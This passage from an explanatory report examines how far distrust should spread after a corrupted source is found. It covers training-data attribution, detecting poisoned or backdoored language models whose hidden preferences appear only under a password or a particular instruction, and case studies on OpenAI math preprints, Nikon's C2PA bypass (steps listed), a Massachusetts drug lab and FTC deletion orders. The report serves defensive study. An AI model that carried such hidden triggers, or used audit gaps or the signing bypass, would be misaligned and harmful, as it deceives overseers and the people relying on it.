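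The computation required is a serious obstacle for large models. Computing a gradient for every training document takes about as much computation as training on all of them once. If the developer trained on each document only once, tracing one behavior through the whole dataset could take about as much computation as retraining. Saving the gradients for reuse is also hard because a full gradient for a 13-billion-parameter model contains 13 billion numbers per example. The software library *dattri-LLM* (2026) stores gradients in a more compact form and runs 3.2 times as fast as the fastest earlier libraries on average. That makes tracing a small fine-tuning set easier, but a threefold speedup is modest for a dataset of hundreds of billions of words. To limit computation and storage, *Where Did It Go Wrong* (2025) compares the model's internal representations of texts instead of working with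 all its parameters.

The methods can also disagree. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one type of method may give an incomplete picture, and that someone could choose the method that supports the answer they want. If the city and the supplier of document 7 disagreed about who caused an error, each might find a method that supports its side. Removing the highest-ranked documents and retraining a small model would test the ranking better than the scores do.

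When poison is rare, most of a method's flags may be wrong, as with retracted papers and agent logs, but these false alarms do little harm. If a method wrongly flagged one clean document in 100,000, discarding them all would remove only 0.001% of the model's training data. Overtainting does much less harm here than it does with finished reports, so the city can discard training documents on weak evidence.

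Subliminal learning is harder to trace. If the student learned from the frequencies of numbers across 10,000 lists, each list contributed only a little, and ranking the lists by influence may not reveal any that stand out. In that case, it is more useful to know that all the lists came from the same teacher.

### Testing a model that is too expensive to retrain

General performance tests are little help in detecting a backdoor. In the agent experiment by Hu and colleagues, poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% on general tests after their early training, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) studies how the error on ordinary text grows with the share of corrupted data. Measuring that error can help detect widespread damage, but a backdoored model can still perform normally on ordinary text.

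A standard check on unlearning, which tests whether the model still treats the deleted examples as familiar, can also make unlearning look more complete than it is. Most of the unlearning methods appeared to have worked when Pawelczyk and colleagues used this check. They then hid a faint random pattern in some training examples and measured whether the model still responded to that exact pattern after unlearning. This more sensitive test showed that none of the methods had fully removed the examples' influence.

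The city should therefore test for the behavior it fears. For document 7, staff can ask the model directly how long the battery lasts and give it tasks that depend on the answer, such as drawing up a replacement budget. Feng and colleagues recommend combining direct and everyday questions because direct ones can miss most of the effect. When asked for a favorite animal, many of their student models answered "Qwen", the name of the model, but they mentioned the teacher model's favorite animal in stories.

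The instructions surrounding a question can also hide the effect. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a student model on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, with a short opening instruction that called the student ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers when given that same instruction, but in 0.9% when the instruction called it Qwen. The city should test its model with the instructions it used in training and with those that staff use now.

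These answers mean little without a comparison. Fine-tuning on any data changes a model, so the original model is an imperfect control. A better control is the same original model fine-tuned on similar clean data with the same training settings. The city could train a small control model this way even if it couldn't afford to repeat the full training, although a small model may not show a behavior that a larger one would.

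The number of attempts matters for rare behavior. If an unwanted answer has probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of missing it in *n* independent attempts is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

With *p* at 1%, 300 attempts would miss it about 5% of the time. With *p* at 0.1%, the city would need about 3,000 attempts for the same assurance. These figures apply only to the prompts the city tests, so even a million ordinary questions could miss a backdoor that responds to a phrase none of them contains.

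Auditing programs can question a model more broadly for signs of hidden loyalties or preferences. In the experiments by Draganov and colleagues, these programs sometimes detected the poisoned models, but they did worse when a model showed its preference only after being given a password. A clean audit is therefore weak evidence that a model has no backdoor with an unknown trigger.

If the tests find a changed behavior, the city can use it to narrow the search through the model's past answers. If the behavior has a known trigger, staff can look for prompts that contained it. If the model learned a false battery lifetime, they can recheck answers about replacement dates, running costs and purchases, including answers that never state the figure. The city can keep using answers about ticket prices unless the tests show a change there too. If the city suspects a backdoor but can't identify the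 trigger, it can't narrow the search this way, and staff need to use evidence from outside the model to check any answer that could do serious harm.

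## Case reports: how institutions drew the boundary

In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers knew which source they had corrupted and could check what a cleanup missed. Institutions usually know much less. OpenAI, the camera maker Nikon, the highest court in Massachusetts and privacy regulators on both sides of the Atlantic have each had to decide how much else to distrust after a known failure. Two of these cases have little to do with AI, but they raise the same problem on a larger scale than the bus report.

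### A sign error in OpenAI's mathematics release

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three the next day and left the rest up. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others used, according to *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that another 14 had needed repairs by October 10.

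OpenAI therefore drew the line at recorded dependence. This approach suits mathematics because a proof has to state the earlier results it uses. For example, one paper in the release proves that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues point out that this proof depends on two other new papers in the release. If either of those failed, the proof would fail too, unless someone could establish the missing step another way. As with retracted papers, a citation alone doesn't establish dependence. Four papers in the release cite the release's main result on the Riemann zeta function, but they may not all use it.

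The sign error invalidated a proof but did not show that the theorem was false. One of the withdrawn manuscripts was about Weil classes on abelian eightfolds, part of a long-standing question in geometry called the Hodge conjecture, and its claim remains unproved. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of the release, lists another result on a closely related part of the Hodge conjecture. The shared subject is not a reason to withdraw that result, although it might be a reason to check it sooner.

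Many of the manuscripts had stronger protection. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* explains that the company also released proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Leech and colleagues put the share of results with a complete Lean proof at 42%, or about 156 of the 372. A complete Lean proof must include or import a checked proof of everything it relies on, so it still holds if a written paper it draws on turns out to contain a mistake.

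Lean verifies that a proof matches its formal statement, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the problem in the paper's title. The formal statement of the zeta function result is nine lines long and uses a standard definition, which leaves little room for a mismatch. Longer statements that define new objects need more careful reading.

OpenAI withdrew what depended on the failed construction. It left in place about 216 results that had no complete computer-checked proof in Lean, with a general warning in the repository. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes the warning: "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

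The flag was justified, because mistakes in AI-written proofs may be much more common than three withdrawals and 14 repairs suggest. OSVerify, an AI system for checking mathematics, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on major problems. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions survived revision. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) adds that OpenAI's models had overlooked them. It is unclear how many of the eleven preprints belonged to the October release, and the results come from the checker's developers. Still, they suggest that a mistake is weak evidence against a theorem and that many mistakes can be repaired.

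Passing a review by another model is also weak evidence that a proof is sound. In one case from *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, OSVerify found a major error in an AI-assisted manuscript, and GPT-6 Pro repaired it. Three further reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found another error that broke the proof.

Little work was lost in the three withdrawals. The 14 repaired manuscripts remained available, and OpenAI estimates that an average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing, so the model could easily try the failed problems again. Most of the remaining risk falls on mathematicians who build on an unchecked paper. All 722 manuscripts came from one model, which may have made similar mistakes in papers that never cite one another, and a list of citations can't reveal those mistakes. OpenAI published its prompts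 and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten results, so outsiders have little to work from when they try to find out how an error arose.

### Nikon's image certificates

Nikon had to deal with a failure that left no useful way to trace one output to another. In 2025 it introduced an authenticity service that follows a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. Nikon said the service was mainly for media organizations and creators whose work has to be highly trustworthy. The Z6 III was the first camera to support it.

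A camera with the service holds a secret digital key and a certificate that vouches for the key. When someone takes a picture, the camera calculates a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with the key. Anyone can confirm with a checking tool that the file has not changed since it was signed and that the certificate is valid. The signature can't show whether the scene in front of the lens was real. It also can't show that the image came through the lens, unless the camera refuses to sign anything else.

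In September 2025 Adam Horshack, a photographer who writes for the site Nikon Rumors, found a way around that condition. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) describes the steps:

1. He made an image file on a camera without the authenticity service.
2. He moved its memory card to a Z6 III that had the service.
3. He set that camera to multiple exposure, a mode that combines pictures, and chose the file on the card as one of the two.
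4. He took the other picture with the lens cap on, which added only black.

The camera signed the result as its own, and a public checking tool accepted it. Nikon suspended the service almost immediately. In a notice reproduced in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025), the company said only that it had confirmed "an issue" and was working to resolve it.

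The suspension did not solve the problem, because cameras that already had a certificate could still sign images. Horshack used such a camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) notes that the signed picture was an exact digital copy of the AI image, while his first demonstration had used a photograph of a screenshot.

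Nikon then announced that it would revoke every certificate it had issued, as Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports. This boundary covered every picture signed under the service, including ordinary photographs by people who had never used multiple exposure. Revocation removed the evidence that the service was meant to provide for these photographs, but it did not make them false. A newspaper that had relied on a signature now had to establish the picture's origin another way, such as by asking the photographer for the original files.

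A narrower boundary would have been hard to defend. Nikon could not safely keep trusting pictures signed before Horshack's report, because someone else might have found the flaw earlier. Revoking only the certificate on Horshack's camera would have left other owners free to use the same trick. Nikon might have been able to distrust only multiple-exposure pictures, but that would have required a reliable record of the mode in each signed file and checking tools that acted on it. Nikon withdrew the authority of all the signatures because a valid one no longer distinguished a genuine picture from a false one.

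Revocation also works only if the people relying on a certificate learn about it. *Photo news*, a column on the German technology site heise online, reports that some sites for checking images still accepted Horshack's falsified ones. Nikon's decision therefore led some sites to reject genuine images while others continued to accept falsified ones. Researchers writing medical reviews overlooked retractions in much the same way.

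### The Massachusetts drug laboratory

Annie Dookhan worked as a chemist at the Hinton laboratory in Boston from 2003 to 2012, testing substances that police had seized. Prosecutors used the drug certificates she signed to prove that a substance was, for example, cocaine. In 2011 her supervisors discovered that she had taken 90 samples from the evidence safe without signing them out and had then forged a colleague's initials in the log. She later admitted to investigators that she had grouped similar-looking samples, tested only a few and reported results for all of them. She also admitted contaminating some negative samples to turn them positive. In 2013 she pleaded guilty to charges that included tampering with evidence and was sentenced to three to five years in prison.

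The certificates identified the cases Dookhan had worked on, but no record showed which results she had made up. In *Commonwealth v. Scott* (2014), Massachusetts's highest court, the Supreme Judicial Court, observed that even truthful testimony from Dookhan would be unlikely to establish what she had done in a particular case. It therefore ruled that any defendant whose certificate she had signed could rely on a presumption of serious government misconduct, which prosecutors could not rebut.

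That presumption was not enough to overturn a conviction. Most of the defendants had pleaded guilty, and each of them still had to show a reasonable probability that they would have refused the plea had they known about the misconduct. In this report's terms, the court applied suspicion broadly but still required a separate check for each output.

The checks went too slowly. Defendants had to find out that Dookhan had handled their evidence, get a lawyer and file a motion. Some had reason to fear that reopening a case could bring a longer sentence, until the court ruled that out in 2015 in *Bridgeman v. District Attorney for the Suffolk District*. Prosecutors mailed notices to the people affected in 2016, but the court later found the notices inadequate. When the court took up the matter again in January 2017, more than 20,000 defendants still had unresolved cases.

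Reviewing that many cases individually would have overwhelmed the public defenders. If each case took ten hours, 20,000 cases would take 200,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for 100 lawyers. The court also held that when government misconduct has harmed a large number of people, the remedy has to be timely and practical as well as fair. Under the cost rule described earlier, the work of reviewing the cases had become one reason to discard them.

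In its 2017 *Bridgeman* decision, the court still declined to dismiss everything at once, as the defendants had asked and one dissenting justice would have done. It set up a procedure that reversed the burden of action:

1. Within 90 days, district attorneys had to go through their lists and give up every case that they would not or could not prosecute again.
2. To keep a conviction, they had to certify that they could prove at a new trial what the substance was, without Dookhan's certificate or testimony.
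3. The remaining defendants would receive a clearer notice and access to a lawyer. If there were not enough lawyers, the court could order a further remedy, including dismissal.

The second step requires independent support for the conviction. A prosecutor might provide it by having another chemist retest what remained of the sample, but confidence that the defendant was guilty would not be enough. Until 2017 defendants had to act to get their convictions overturned. After that, a conviction was overturned unless a prosecutor could show other evidence and thought the case worth keeping.

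In April 2017 the court dismissed 21,587 cases, and the prosecutors kept only a few hundred. That split depended more on how many cases were worth proving again than on how often Dookhan's results were wrong. Many of the substances in the dismissed cases were probably what the certificates said they were, and prosecutors had little reason to retry an old possession case after the defendant had served the sentence, even when a retest was possible.

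Dismissing the cases erased some valid convictions. But the slow process before 2017 had left people with convictions based on unreliable evidence, which could affect their jobs, housing or immigration status for years. Dismissal also could not restore the time people had spent in prison.

Limiting distrust to the certificates one chemist signed is safe only if that chemist could not have affected other people's results. The state's inspector general concluded in 2014 that Dookhan was the only person at the laboratory who acted maliciously. In another scandal, the chemist Sonja Farak used drugs from the state laboratory in Amherst, including some from colleagues' samples. A colleague's genuine signature did not show that Farak had left the sample alone, so in 2018 the same court drew a wider boundary. It dismissed convictions based on Farak's own certificates and on tests by any chemist at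 that laboratory from 2009 onward.

### Models built from unlawfully held data

Regulators sometimes have to decide what should happen to a model when its developer had no right to the training data. The photographs used to train a face-recognition system, for example, may be genuine and the system may be accurate, so they are not a corrupted source as defined here. But regulators face much the same question about how far the fault spreads.

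The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has in several cases ordered companies to delete models as well as data. In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had obtained Facebook users' data deceptively, to destroy the data and any algorithms derived even partly from it.

A 2021 settlement with Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app called Ever, applied the idea to face recognition. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about when it applied face recognition to their photos and had kept photos after promising to delete them. It had also combined faces from users' photos with public datasets to develop its technology. The settlement required the company to delete:

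- the photos and videos of users who had deactivated their accounts;
- face embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a face, where users had not given express consent to their creation;
- every face-recognition model or algorithm that it had developed with users' photos or videos.

The last item applied regardless of how much the photos had contributed. The company would have had to delete the model even if users' photos had supplied only 1% of the training images and the rest had come from public datasets. Nobody had to show that the model would have worked differently without the photos. The result resembles the conservative taint rule.

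The order had a different purpose, though. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, said it made Everalbum "forfeit the fruits of its deception." A company that could keep the model after deleting the photos would keep much of what it had gained by misleading people. Testing whether the model needed the photos would also have made the penalty depend on technical evidence that the company largely controlled.

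In 2022 the FTC reached a similar settlement over Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children from the company formerly called Weight Watchers. The agency alleged that the app had collected children's data without properly notifying parents or getting their consent. The companies behind the app had to pay a $1.5 million penalty and delete the unlawfully collected data, along with any models or algorithms developed from it.

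Orders like these require a company to know which data went into which model. A company with good records can delete the affected models and keep the others. Without those records, it may have to delete sound models or risk breaching the order. Unlearning may not solve the problem, because it often leaves some of the data's influence behind, and orders that cover every model developed with the data don't include it as an alternative.

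The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the privacy authorities of the European Union, has taken a less uniform approach. Ireland's authority asked it for guidance, and the board replied in December 2024 with Opinion 28/2024. One of the questions was whether unlawful use of personal data in developing a model makes later use of the model unlawful too. The answer depends on what remains in the model and who is using it:

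| Situation | Effect on later use |
|---|---|
| The model still contains personal data, and the developer uses it | Authorities decide case by case, looking at whether development and use have separate purposes and how the missing legal basis affects later use |
| The model still contains personal data, and another organization uses it | That organization should have made an appropriate assessment of whether the developer used data unlawfully |
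| The developer made the model anonymous before anyone used it | The earlier breach should not affect later use, provided that use involves no personal data or has its own lawful basis for any new data |

A model counts as anonymous here only if there is an insignificant chance that someone could extract personal data about the people in its training set, or obtain the data by questioning the model. The assessment must consider all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. A developer's claim that the model is anonymous isn't enough, because authorities are supposed to examine the evidence, such as documented tests of attempts to extract data.

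The opinion's test is therefore whether a model contains traces of people, while most of the methods described earlier are based on effects on outputs. These criteria can give different results. A face-recognition model might reveal nothing about anyone in its training set even though all its accuracy comes from their photos. The opinion would not bar later use of that model solely because of the earlier breach, but an order like Everalbum's would require the company to delete it.

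Anonymity also doesn't excuse the original breach. Authorities can still fine the developer or order it to erase the unlawfully used part of a dataset. If partial erasure isn't possible, they can require deletion of the whole dataset or the model, depending on the circumstances and on proportionality. The board's opinion explains how to assess cases but leaves these choices to national authorities.

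### Comparing the boundaries

| Case | What brought an output under suspicion | What could save it | Main danger of the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's manuscripts | Using the failed construction | A valid proof that avoids it | Similar errors in papers with no recorded link |
| Nikon's pictures | A certificate issued under the flawed service | Evidence of origin from outside the service | Genuine pictures lose their authentication |
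| Dookhan's cases | Her signature on the drug certificate | Other proof of what the substance was | Valid convictions fall, or misconduct reaches beyond the signature |
| FTC orders | Development with the unlawfully held data, even in part | Nothing in the model's performance | Useful models are lost |
| Opinion 28/2024 | Unlawful use of personal data in development | Anonymity, or a lawful basis on the facts | Developers keep a benefit from the breach |

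OpenAI could have set its boundary by shared handler, as Massachusetts did. One model wrote all 722 manuscripts, just as one chemist signed all the certificates on the prosecutors' lists. But withdrawing everything by the model to catch errors in the results without complete Lean proofs would also have removed about 156 results that had them.

Several differences justify the narrower line. A sign error is an honest mistake, so it gives less reason to suspect unrelated work than fabrication does. Readers can also check a proof by reading it, whereas nobody can tell from a drug certificate whether the chemist ran the test. Finally, a mathematician is free to ignore a doubtful manuscript, which a defendant can't do with a conviction.

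The city could draw any of these boundaries for the bus report, depending on what it learns about document 7. If the document contains an honest mistake, it may be enough to distrust only the work recorded as depending on it. If it came from a supplier who fabricated other tests, the city should distrust everything from that supplier, even where no note refers to document 7. If the agent's system for confirming where documents came from has a flaw, the city can no longer rely on that system for any document and needs outside evidence for the important ones.

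None of the institutions measured how well its boundary worked. Nobody knows how many of the 21,587 dismissed cases involved a wrong test result, how many false pictures other people signed with Nikon cameras, or how many of OpenAI's remaining manuscripts contain a fatal error. Without those numbers, we can't calculate how much good work each decision discarded or how much bad work it missed.

These cases are also unrepresentative, because they became public when the failure was large, embarrassing or the subject of legal action. An organization that quietly corrected three internal reports, or failed to, would not appear among them. The institutions had different aims. A court has to protect people's rights even when most of the evidence may be accurate, and the FTC wants to remove the reward for deception. Neither aim determines what the city should do with an accurate note from a disreputable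 source.

Massachusetts comes closest to a comparison because it tried case-by-case review for years before moving to mass dismissal. But by 2017 many defendants had finished their sentences, so prosecutors gave up less by dismissing cases than they would have at the start. The number of cases resolved by mass dismissal is therefore not evidence of what would have happened if the court had ordered the same procedure in 2012.
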